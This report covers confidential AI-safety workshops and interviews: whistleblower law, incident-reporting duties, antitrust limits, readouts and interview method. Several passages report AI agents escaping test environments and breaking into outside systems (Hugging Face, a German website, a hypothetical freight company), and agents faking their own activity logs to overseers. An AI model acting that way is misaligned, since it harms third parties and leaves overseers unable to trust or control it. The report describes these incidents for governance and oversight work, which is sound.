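SB 53's strongest protection applies only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This clearly covers a researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities, but may not cover an engineer who maintains training data, even if she sees the same test results. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. Newsom's panel wants to add contractors and former employees. California's general whistleblower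 law still protects current employees outside the group who report violations of law.

A protected employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a protected colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

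A closed workshop is not on this list of recipients. An engineer who describes a failed safeguard at one has not made a protected report, however serious the failure, and her employer may be able to dismiss her for it. She might be protected for telling the Attorney General the same thing.

Whistleblower law tends to protect reports of illegality rather than danger, an older problem that is only partly solved. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali et al. argue that hardly anyone could prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

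SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must provide "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. But this helps only people who reported a breach of SB 53 or a catastrophic danger. A product that harms children one at a time would not count as a catastrophic danger, which requires 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident.

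According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, legislators dropped whistleblower protection from the final version of New York's RAISE Act. The state's general labour law still protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but they usually have to try to notify the employer before going to a public body.

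The pending federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would also cover current and former employees and independent contractors. According to The Legal 500, they could report security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026. Until it passes, federal protection depends on whether the complaint fits another law, such as a securities fraud law.

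#### Protection in the EU and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers a wider group, including contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders who learn of a breach through work. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A person with reasonable grounds to believe a report is true can go straight to an authority. She does not violate any restriction on disclosure if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She can go public if the authorities fail to act, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

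The directive still centres on breaches of law, so a lawful but frightening experiment may fall outside it. British law, which covers many of Google DeepMind's staff, protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger even if nobody has broken a rule. Disclosures outside the company and the official bodies must meet stricter conditions, and one made at a workshop would seldom meet them.

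### An undisclosed incident

Suppose the monitoring workshop takes place in February 2027, after New York's law takes effect and before California changes its own. Over lunch the engineer says that three weeks ago one of her company's agents got out of a test environment, logged in to a freight company's server and copied some files. Her company fixed the weakness. As far as she knows, nobody has told the freight company or any authority. A colleague, a researcher from a competitor, a British official and the organiser are at the table.

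Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which had not been public until then, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

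#### Must the developer report it?

The incident probably would not be reportable under the state laws. Nobody died or was injured, and the loss was small, so only the definition involving deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena considered the Hugging Face intrusion under the same definition. The agents had evaded restrictions, but it was unclear in July whether they had hidden what they were doing. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to test hacking, though presumably not to make agents attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought a materially higher catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to establish.

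California's emergency office agreed that no report was necessary. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR's report later that month described agents faking parts of their own activity logs, which makes the case for deception considerably stronger than when Snow spoke. The report doesn't establish whether the incident showed a higher catastrophic risk, and the freight company's case is milder still. If the incident did qualify, the engineer's employer would already have missed California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour one.

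The EU may require a report. If the company has signed the code of practice, it should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The company could argue that copying a few files is not serious, or that an unreleased model tested in California is outside the AI Act, though neither argument is certain to succeed.

The freight company may also have a duty to report. If the files contain personal data about people in the EU, data protection law usually requires it to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The people at the lunch know about the breach but the company doesn't, so the 72 hours won't start until someone tells it.

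#### What each person must and may do

| Person | Must | May |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Tell her company's incident team if it does not know, where policy requires this | Report to California's Attorney General if she meets SB 53's conditions |
| Colleague | Follow the same policy, which may also require him to report the conversation | Report on the same conditions |
| Competitor's researcher | Nothing in most cases | Ask her own company to check for the weakness, without revealing where she heard of it |
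| British official | Carry out the duties she declared at the start, which may include reporting evidence of a crime | Encourage the developer to report, through the engineer |
| Organiser | Nothing, unless an ethics protocol requires it | Urge the engineer to report and help her find a lawyer |

The engineer may have trouble meeting SB 53's conditions. If her company did not have to report the incident, its silence does not break the law. She could argue that an agent capable of breaking into outside systems poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, but a freight company's files are weak evidence of that. She may have a stronger case based on her company's promises. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the framework says that her company will notify the victims of any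 escaped agent, she has good grounds to report that it has broken that promise.

Any other guest may use the channel that SB 53 provides for the public, though the state doesn't have to review what they submit. The sample promise makes such a report difficult, because naming the developer reveals the speaker's employer, while saying only that "a developer's agent broke into a company" gives the state nothing to investigate. The promise's exception for imminent harm wouldn't cover copied freight files, but it would cover an agent that was still inside a hospital's network and altering drug doses.

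The organiser should talk to the engineer first. She has the evidence, she can name her own company without exposing anyone else, and she may be able to persuade it to warn the freight company before any outsider gets involved. If she refuses, the organiser has to decide whether the public interest justifies breaking the promise. This incident is three weeks old and apparently over, so I think most organisers would keep the promise, and the freight company might never learn what happened.

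#### What the organiser should have said

The sample promise already asks guests with reporting duties to explain them at the start. Before a discussion likely to touch on real incidents, the chair should add something like this:

> Telling this group about a danger does not count as reporting it to an authority, and the law may not protect you if your employer objects. If you know of an incident that your company has not disclosed, we ask that you take legal advice before describing it here. You can usually make the general point without naming the model, the date or the victim. Our promise does not stop anyone from making a report that the law requires or protects.

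If the engineer had heard this warning, she might have said only that agents can escape from a common kind of test environment. The other guests would still have learned about the containment problem, and the official would have had no particular incident to report. The last sentence of the warning also keeps the institute from appearing to forbid lawful whistleblowing.

### Whether to have reporting exceptions

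Exceptions to confidentiality can discourage the engineer from mentioning the incident, and then neither the organiser nor the authorities learn about it. Arnold and Llerena identify a similar problem in regulation. A company that has to report only what its risk assessments uncover has a reason to assess less thoroughly. Workshop guests can similarly avoid hearing things they would have to report by not asking awkward questions.

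On the other hand, a promise of confidentiality without exceptions can leave twenty people aware of a danger and each feeling honour-bound to keep quiet. This matters more for AI than for most industries because the reporting laws miss so much. As IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* argues, what outsiders learn about an incident below the states' reporting thresholds depends on voluntary disclosure, and a closed workshop may be the first place anyone outside the company hears of it.

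Aviation offers some evidence that people may still speak up when a promise to protect them has narrow exceptions. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots, controllers and others, and it has received more than two million. The aviation regulator promises not to use the reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. However, filing a report can also spare a pilot the penalty for an unintentional violation. A lab engineer who speaks at a workshop gets no such benefit, so the exceptions may deter her more.

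Hiding reporting duties that come from law or office would mean getting people to speak candidly by misleading them, so the disagreement is about discretionary exceptions to confidentiality. A narrow exception for imminent death or serious injury seems justified, because few engineers will come to a workshop intending to reveal such a danger, and so it would deter few of them from speaking. A wider exception for anything "in the public interest" would probably silence engineers.

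## Running a no-record meeting

A no-record meeting needs more planning than a recorded one because nobody can check a transcript later to settle what the group thought. The organiser has to ask the right question, collect the answers and agree a summary before people leave. The imaginary workshop on monitoring, with twenty guests, could follow this three-hour timetable.

| Minutes | Step | Reason |
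|---|---|---|
| 15 | The chair reads out the promise and the banned topics, and guests explain their reporting duties | Everyone knows the terms before anyone says something sensitive |
| 10 | Everyone answers the main question on paper | Nobody has yet heard a senior person's answer |
| 45 | Each guest speaks for two minutes | No single guest can take over |
| 45 | Small groups discuss the main disagreements | Quieter people find it easier to speak |
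| 25 | The whole group considers the minority's case | The majority may have missed something |
| 10 | Everyone answers the same question again on paper | The organiser learns how far the discussion moved people |
| 30 | The chair reads out a draft readout, the unattributed summary for publication, and guests correct it | Everyone still remembers what they said |

The advice in this section rests more on experience and common sense than on experiments. Guest and colleagues based their guide for organisers of international AI safety meetings on handbooks on unofficial diplomacy, their own judgement, and past events such as the Pugwash Conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed arms control. They acknowledge that they have limited experience of AI safety dialogues. They want participants to converge on actions, whereas an organiser who collects risk judgements needs to know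 how far participants disagree. Their advice on building trust is therefore more useful here than their advice on finding a shared position.

### Deciding the question

In September 2023, US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held the first of nine AI Insight Forums, closed meetings where senators listened to executives, researchers, union leaders and campaigners. He asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. Schumer took this as a message that Congress had to try to act, according to *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, the Senate Democrats' transcript of his comments afterwards. But the question was so broad that a chief executive and a union president could both raise their hands while wanting very different laws.

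Miller (2023) reports in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* that at the eighth forum, on doomsday scenarios, Schumer gave each of seventeen guests thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)". These are slang for the probabilities that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, turns out catastrophically or well. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a double-digit figure but didn't think it useful to pin down an exact one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question because people can still decide what happens. Two people could also give different numbers without disagreeing if one was thinking of the next ten years and the other of the next century.

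A better question is about something the guests know and is precise enough for them to disagree on. At the monitoring workshop, the host could ask, "If today's best model hid a dangerous plan during a long task, would its developer's monitoring software catch it more often than not?" Engineers and evaluators can answer that from their own tests.

The organiser should also work out which parts of the subject need a closed meeting. Senate guests submitted written statements that the public could read, and workshop guests can do the same with anything they are willing to say in public.

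### Whom to invite

Inviting staff from rival labs helps participants find out whether a problem is widespread. An engineer whose monitor misses hidden plans can't tell whether her team made a mistake or the method is weak until she hears from another company. But she may be reluctant to describe the failure to a competitor, and her employer may not let her attend. Guest and colleagues suggest a rule against sharing technical specifics, partly to reassure employers who fear that rivals will learn how to build more powerful systems. An organiser could bring the labs together to discuss a general method and meet each lab separately to discuss its unreleased models.

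Including managers in the same meeting as their staff is riskier. A promise of non-attribution keeps names from outsiders, but it can't stop a manager from hearing what her own engineer says. But managers know why the company made its decisions, and they can change those decisions. They could join for the last half-hour, once the chair has a summary without names.

The number of guests from each company matters too. If a developer sends one person, any remark that outsiders trace to that developer must be hers. If it sends three, she is harder to identify, but two colleagues can report her. Inviting three people from different teams, none of whom manages another, is probably the best compromise.

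Officials can act on what they hear, and they know which facts a government lacks. But they have duties to keep records and report, and some company staff will start lobbying when an official is present. The organiser can invite officials to ask questions at the start, leave for the discussion, and return for the readout.

Guest and colleagues recommend choosing people who follow the meeting's rules, can look beyond official positions and want to solve the problem. The first two criteria are sensible for any closed meeting, but the third would tend to exclude people who think the problem is exaggerated. A finding that "experts are worried" would then partly reflect the guest list. The Senate's ninth forum, on national security, shows how much the list can matter. Miller counted two civil society groups and one union among its 21 guests, and the participants spent little time on the dangers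 of expanding military AI.

Russell was surprised that senators had invited people with a financial interest to the forum on extreme risk. Excluding such people from the monitoring workshop would be a mistake, because the nine lab staff know the software best. The organiser can ask all guests to declare their interests, including the outside evaluators, whose work depends on access to the labs.

#### When the guest list gives people away

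A published guest list can undo a promise of non-attribution. Russell told Miller that several people at the eighth forum had put p(doom) at zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with money at stake. He named nobody, but the Senate had published all seventeen guests' names. Readers can therefore pick out the handful who work for or invest in AI companies and guess, perhaps wrongly, that each answered zero.

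Before publication, the organiser can test whether the draft readout reveals who said what by giving it and the guest list to a colleague who missed the meeting and asking her to guess. If any of her guesses are right, the organiser should publish fewer names or less detail.

### Closed doors, non-attribution and recordings

Schumer argued that ordinary hearings, which centre on senators' questions, would not work for a subject as complex as AI. According to VentureBeat, he wanted "the best of the best" to talk to one another while senators listened. His co-host Todd Young said the format would let senators explore the issues in depth while leaving legislation to the committees. More than 60 senators came to the first forum. Schumer said afterwards that the guests had talked to each other "unvarnished". Senator Cynthia Lummis, who had expected very little, said she learned a lot.

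Senator Elizabeth Warren, who also attended, called closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent" for making laws and asked why even the press had to stay outside. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, had objected to earlier closed Senate briefings, arguing that Congress should work in the open and publish any risks that senators had identified. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who took part in the second forum, told VentureBeat that people can be more direct when they don't have to stick to public talking points, but that nobody is accountable for what they say.

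The critics have the stronger case, at least about the first forum. Its 22 guests included the heads of Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and their attendance was public. Guests described the meeting to reporters, and Schumer told the press that Bill Gates had talked about feeding the hungry. A chief executive who expects this will probably say much the same as at a public hearing, so senators may have gained little candour by denying the public a transcript. A think tank has more to gain from meeting privately if it invites junior staff and withholds their names. The public also has less need of a transcript, because a think tank isn't writing the law.

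Organisers can record a meeting without attributing what people say. In December 2025 The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, held two closed sessions at its Athens Roundtable, which met in London that year. In one, 76 experts discussed "red lines" (AI uses and behaviours that nobody should allow), and in the other, 36 experts discussed serious incidents. Both sessions included people from frontier AI companies and followed the Chatham House Rule. Staff still transcribed the discussions, removed the names and analysed the text with a software platform called deliberAIde, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* and *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*.

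Transcribing a meeting is compatible with the Chatham House Rule, which does not mention recordings. A transcript lets the organiser check a summary against what people said. However, a lab employee who hears "Chatham House Rule" may assume that nobody is recording her, and a court can demand a transcript. An organiser who wants one should say so in the invitation, name the software company that will process it, and give a deletion date. An organiser who has promised to keep no record should make sure that no video-call service or guest's note-taking app is transcribing automatically.

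### Getting people to disagree

Guests should write down their answers before anyone speaks, because a respected person's opinion can change what others are willing to say. Even unsigned slips let the chair compare what people wrote with what they say aloud. If nine people write that they distrust the monitoring and only two say so, the other seven may be deferring to someone in the room. A later section covers ways to keep these ballots secret.

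Other signs of deference are less precise, such as speaker after speaker beginning by agreeing with the same person, or junior staff answering only questions of fact. A chair can cause deference without meaning to. Schumer opened the national security forum with about 450 words that mentioned China or the Chinese eight times, then put the first few questions to Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Schmidt called for more government funding to speed up AI development, and most of the other technology representatives did too, according to people Miller spoke to. They may well have thought so already, since the money would go to companies like theirs, but because Schmidt spoke first, it is impossible to tell.

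When a manager is present, the chair can read out several of the written answers and ask the group to discuss the reasons in them, so that nobody has to say which answer is theirs. The common practice of letting the most junior people speak first and the chair and funders last works badly in this case, because a junior engineer has to commit herself before she knows what her manager thinks.

Limits on each person's speaking time also help. The fourth Senate forum allowed two hours for sixteen guests. Several of them told Miller's publication that Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable share of the time. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to say more about unfair lending algorithms but said there was no time to raise her hand again.

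Asking "Does anyone disagree?" often produces silence. A chair who has the participants' written answers can instead say, "Seven of you think this monitoring would work. What have the other thirteen got wrong?" Anyone can answer that, including people in the majority who see the minority's point.

Some disagreements are misunderstandings, so Guest and colleagues advise facilitators to point out when people are talking past each other. At the monitoring workshop, engineers might mean that the software catches hidden plans in tests, while evaluators doubt that it would do so among millions of real conversations, and both could be right. Guest and colleagues also repeat a story from a veteran of unofficial diplomacy, who noticed that each side thought its own politics was messy and the other side's orderly. Each was therefore waiting for the other to move first, and pointing this out broke the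 deadlock.

They recommend small working groups when a meeting is stuck, because a few people can more easily find a position everyone shares. In a meeting that collects risk judgements, the small groups should also report their disagreements, because these may be the most useful thing they learned and a compromise could hide them.

### What rivals must not discuss

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court can infer such an agreement from private talks followed by similar behaviour, even if nobody signed anything. A workshop with nine employees of three competing companies therefore has to exclude some subjects from discussion.

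Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares safety talks with the sharing of cyber-threat information, which US authorities said in 2014 was unlikely to cause antitrust problems if companies designed it properly. By that comparison, rivals can fairly safely discuss specific vulnerabilities, misuse, incidents and defences. Release dates, spending on training and the pace of development are much riskier. An engineer could say that her monitor misses plans written in computer code. She should not add that her company will delay its next model until March as a result, and a rival should certainly not reply that his company would wait too.

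The Chatham House Rule makes this problem worse, because it lets guests use what they hear. A competitor who learned about the March date could plan a launch around it without breaking the Rule.

In September 2026 subscribers to four chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, their main evidence is an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the public replies from leaders of the other companies. They also cite the July statement that senior lab employees signed. These are only allegations, but lawyers who use public posts this way would be very interested in a private workshop. The plaintiffs say they don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for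 regulation. An organiser can therefore ask guests whether governments should slow AI development, but should not ask what the three labs would agree to do.

European law raises a similar concern. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and agreed not to do better than the law required. Safety researchers who agreed that no lab would monitor its models more closely than the law demands could be making the same mistake.

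#### Whether an exemption would help

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse". Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leading companies from new competitors. OpenAI says it needs no waiver for the safety talks it has held with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

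Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an effort to pass an antitrust exemption as part of the annual defence bill. *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) shows that lawyers were still debating in November whether AI companies needed special protection.

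Organisers have no current official guidance on collaboration between competitors. The authorities withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024, according to the newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*. They were still working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that existing statutes only partly protect companies that coordinate their pace of development. Customers can also sue over conduct that the authorities accept.

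#### Keeping the discussion lawful

At the start, the chair can read out a short list of banned subjects: prices, customers, release dates, training budgets, and plans to speed up or slow down. If someone says something like "we'd hold off if you did", which is the clearest sign of trouble, the chair should stop the conversation at once, and guests should leave if it continues.

Company lawyers often want minutes when competitors meet, because minutes can show that the discussion stayed lawful. But the main advantage of a no-record meeting is that there are no notes to subpoena. A reasonable compromise is to record the agenda, the banned subjects and any interruption by the chair, but nothing people said on the permitted subjects. Some companies will refuse to attend on those terms, and the organiser should find out which ones before booking the room.

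### Writing the readout

The readout is often all that outsiders see of a closed meeting, and it can be influential. Guest and colleagues note that the US National Institutes of Health adopted recommendations from the summary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. But organisers usually write the first draft, and they can easily mistake their own view for the group's.

In December 2024 Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a closed workshop for more than 20 specialists from over six countries. They published a readout without attribution and cautioned that it reflected "some common views" but that participants did not necessarily endorse all of it. Readers can't tell which views were common. The organisers credit the idea of early-warning systems to "some participants" but state as fact that global perceptions of AI risk are "fundamentally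 compatible". Everyone may have agreed with that claim, or it may have come from one small group.

The Future Society similarly warned that the ideas in the readout of its red-lines session had "notable support" but not full consensus. Later in the readout, it reports "strong consensus" for compulsory independent testing before release and concludes that the discussions "underscore growing global consensus" on unacceptable uses of AI. It had helped launch a campaign for red lines three months before the meeting, and it asked participants to name risks they thought nobody should ever permit. A participant who doubted the idea of red lines would have found that question hard to answer. The list of red lines that participants discussed also refers to British and EU investigations that began in January 2026, after the session. The addition is harmless, but it shows that readers can't always separate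 the discussion from what the organiser wrote afterwards.

Agreement between two readouts can also be misleading. Fathom, a nonprofit that runs the Ashby Workshops, promotes a plan for governments to license private bodies to check AI systems, and its *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) recommends such bodies. The Future Society reports that participants in its red-lines session agreed the plan could work, and it links to Fathom's website. A minister who read both might think two groups of experts had reached the same conclusion independently, when both meetings may have got the idea from the same source.

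The stated consensus may be the organiser's rather than the participants' if the readout uses phrases like "participants agreed" without giving numbers, records no objections, or contains conclusions that match the organiser's existing campaign. Even people who attended the same series can disagree about how much agreement there was. Young said the Senate forums had produced no very significant disagreements about the role of government. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, found the tension over regulation "very visible in the room" at the second forum, though not insurmountable.

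#### Quotations and claims nobody can check

The 2026 Ashby Workshops followed the Chatham House Rule, and Fathom published quotations only with explicit consent. Its readout opens by quoting someone who wanted to convey to the public "how crazy fast this feels" from the inside. A quotation like that is more informative than a paragraph of summary, but Fathom placed it directly above a description of a panel with national security experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so readers will assume that one of them said it. Before a speaker agrees to a quotation, she should also see the text around it.

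Fathom also reports that Anthropic told the workshops that Claude, its AI model, now did 100% of the company's coding, up from 40–60% five months earlier. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a figure of more than 80% for the code the company merged in May. The two figures may measure different things, since an engineer can use Claude for every task and still write some of the code herself. Without a record of the workshops, readers can't find out who gave the 100% figure or what that person was counting.

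The chair can prevent some of this during the meeting by asking the speaker how she knows, and whether anyone has published the figure. The readout can then distinguish something a guest measured from something she heard at work. For the monitoring workshop, it might include this passage:

> Twenty people took part: nine from frontier developers, five outside evaluators, four academics and two officials. We asked whether monitoring of today's best model would catch a hidden dangerous plan more often than not. Eleven people answered no before the discussion, and thirteen did afterwards. The seven who still answered yes argued that models cannot yet plan long tasks without writing down their reasoning. One participant described a failed test she had seen herself, but we have not checked her account. The recommendations at the end are ours, and the participants did not vote on them.

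Guests should vote on each finding when the chair reads out the draft, because silence at the end of a long afternoon doesn't mean agreement. If the organiser changes a finding later, they should send it back to everyone.

### When someone breaks the promise

If an academic posts the next morning that "an engineer at one of the big labs" described a failed test at a workshop, the organiser should call the engineer first. She may want the post taken down, or may prefer that nobody draw attention to it. A public complaint would confirm that the meeting took place and that the story came from it.

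The organiser should then phone the academic and ask him to delete the post. He may have misunderstood the rule, especially if the chair rushed through it, and a careless guest doesn't deserve the same treatment as one who leaked deliberately. The other guests need to know what got out so that they can protect themselves, but they don't need to know whom the organiser suspects.

If nobody knows who leaked, the organiser should not investigate hard. Asking guests to show their messages would resemble the phone checks that frightened OpenAI's staff, and it would create new records of who attended. The organiser should instead tell people about the leak before the next meeting and let them decide whether to come. A guest who made a legally protected report has not broken the promise, and the organiser must not punish her for it.

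Sometimes the organiser causes a breach of confidentiality, for example by including a detail in the readout that identifies a participant. The organiser should correct the readout immediately, tell the participant, and offer to help if her employer asks questions. Copies of the first version will probably survive, so the organiser shouldn't tell her that the correction has solved the problem.

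## Interviewing lab staff in confidence

In a private interview, an interviewer can ask an engineer how she knows what she claims, and the engineer can answer without a manager or a rival listening. Readers have only the interviewer's account of the conversation, so they need to know how the interviewer found people, questioned them and chose what to publish.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each, about AI systems that do AI research. The worry is that AI could build better AI, which would build better AI still, until people are no longer needed in the process (an "intelligence explosion"). Seven of the researchers worked at frontier developers and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere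 in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

### Finding people

Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found seven participants by searching for papers on self-improving AI, eight through workshops at two machine learning conferences, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. They asked each person to suggest others who had thought deeply about the subject or might disagree with them.

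Asking participants to recommend people who disagree with them is a good way to find sceptics, but it can reveal who took part. An interviewer who writes "Maria suggested I contact you" reveals that Maria took part, and Maria can guess that the person she recommended did too. It is safer to collect several names from each person, contact only some of them, and never say where a name came from.

Lab staff need a more careful approach than academics do. An employer may be able to read messages sent to a work address, so the interviewer should write to a personal address or talk to people at a conference. After OpenAI's security staff questioned researchers about their Signal chats, some employees may find an encrypted app more alarming than an ordinary phone call, so the interviewer can let them choose.

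### Asking for consent

Severin Field, who conducted the interviews, started recording and read out a script before the first question. He told participants that they could skip questions, that they spoke for themselves rather than their employers, and that he would transcribe the recording within 48 hours and then delete it. They could withdraw or change their answers during those 48 hours. The published paper might include quotes from them, identified by a participant number and a broad job description. They agreed by saying "I confirm".

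Spoken consent suits lab staff because it leaves no signed form with their name on it, although until someone deletes the recording, it proves that they took part. The authors call their participants "anonymous by default", but in this report's terms the interviews were confidential, since Field knew who everyone was. Participants could also review their quotations before publication, so someone must have kept a way to match quotations to people. An interviewer should tell participants who holds that information and when they will destroy it.

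Forty-eight hours is a short time to reconsider, and an engineer may realise that a remark was risky only when she sees it written down weeks later. As long as the key exists, the interviewer can let her withdraw a passage at any time before publication.

The interviewer's tone can also contradict the formal terms. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews its AI interviewing tool had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) quotes the tool's assurance to ordinary workers that it would not attribute anything to them personally. When Li told Anthropic that she could identify some of the scientists in the collection, the company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that its redactions were "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". People tend to remember a friendly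 reassurance better than a consent form, even if Anthropic is right about what participants agreed to.

### Asking questions without leading

Field's protocol has 14 main questions. It begins with what brought the participant to their work, which is easy to answer and helps the interviewer judge what the participant knows at first hand. The next questions cover how AI might speed up AI research, whether companies would release such systems or keep them internal, and what the risks are. The last questions are about possible remedies, including "red lines" and an international treaty.

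The drawback of this order is that participants had discussed automated AI research for most of the interview before Field asked how much it worried them compared with other AI risks. He had also already asked them about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a year. Vivid discussion of one danger probably makes it seem more pressing than dangers nobody has mentioned. An interviewer can reduce this effect by asking "Which risks from AI worry you most?" before naming any, then asking again at the end, though the invitation will already have told participants what the study is about.

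Some of Field's questions gave interviewees room to disagree. He asked whether they expected an intelligence explosion, whether they were sceptical of parts of the idea, and whether remedies might do more harm than good. But he asked only whether automated AI research created or amplified risks, not whether it could make AI safer.

Participants may also react to what they know about the researchers. Field's script named David Krueger as his supervisor. Krueger had already given his views on the record for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. He thought it highly plausible that the world could go from nearly normal to superhuman AI running amok in under a month. A participant who knew this might have played down her doubts, or exaggerated them for the sake of argument.

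The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked people to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. Lab staff need the same instruction, because they can easily repeat the company's view without noticing. Field asked whether participants' colleagues talked about the subject or were worried about it. That question is also useful because a nervous employee may find it easier to say "people on my team are worried" than "I'm worried". The interviewer should still record that answer as a report about other people.

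Follow-up questions, or probes, should ask for evidence and leave the conclusion open. These would suit most interviews about risk:

> What makes you think so? Did you see that yourself or hear about it? When was that, and has anything changed since? What would a colleague who disagrees with you say? What would change your mind?

Field often used a version of the last probe. The probe to avoid is a summary that goes further than the speaker did, such as "So management ignores safety?", because a tired participant may simply agree.

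The journalist Jasmine Sun asks what advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old, which is hard to answer with a prepared line. She told Qureshi that libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics were equally at a loss. The question requires no technical vocabulary and involves no trade secrets, so a researcher can be frank without breaking a contract.

### Recording and keeping transcripts

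Field and colleagues recorded the interviews on Google Meet and transcribed them with either a private copy of OpenAI's Whisper or Otter.AI, a commercial service. They later used Claude, Anthropic's model, to help classify the anonymised transcripts. The participants included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so some were speaking through a system built by their employer or its parent company. Nothing suggests that any company looked at the material, but a worried employee might speak less freely on her employer's video service. An interviewer can avoid this by recording and transcribing on a computer that nobody else controls.

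Some people will talk only if they are not recorded. The interviewer can then take notes, read important sentences back to check them, and avoid quotation marks for anything reconstructed from memory. As a compromise, the interviewer can record the general discussion and switch off the recorder for specific incidents. Whether an interview is recorded also affects what a court could later obtain.

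Field promised to delete even the anonymised transcripts once the research was complete. This protects participants, but nobody can then check his reading of the transcripts. Vael Gates instead published most of the transcripts from an earlier project, a set of interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. The interviews covered the future of AI and the researchers' responses to arguments that advanced systems might be dangerous. Gates first released eleven transcripts. A later website held 83, after helpers had anonymised them and the interviewees had given permission. Outsiders could therefore look for remarks that the team's analysis had missed. However, Gates was studying how researchers respond to particular arguments, so the transcripts are weaker evidence of what worried them before anyone raised the subject.

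### Turning interviews into counts

Researchers count opinions by labelling passages with the view they express, a process called coding. Field read the transcripts and devised the codes himself. Nobody else coded the same passages, so the authors could not measure how often a second reader would have disagreed.

For the charts, the researchers gave Claude one transcript at a time to classify the participant's position. Their sample prompt also gives the participant's type of organisation, so Claude's classification of ambiguous answers may have been influenced by what lab employees or academics usually think. This is a serious weakness because one of the paper's main findings is a difference between those two groups. A better method is to hide the affiliation, have two people code some of the transcripts separately, and publish how often they agree.

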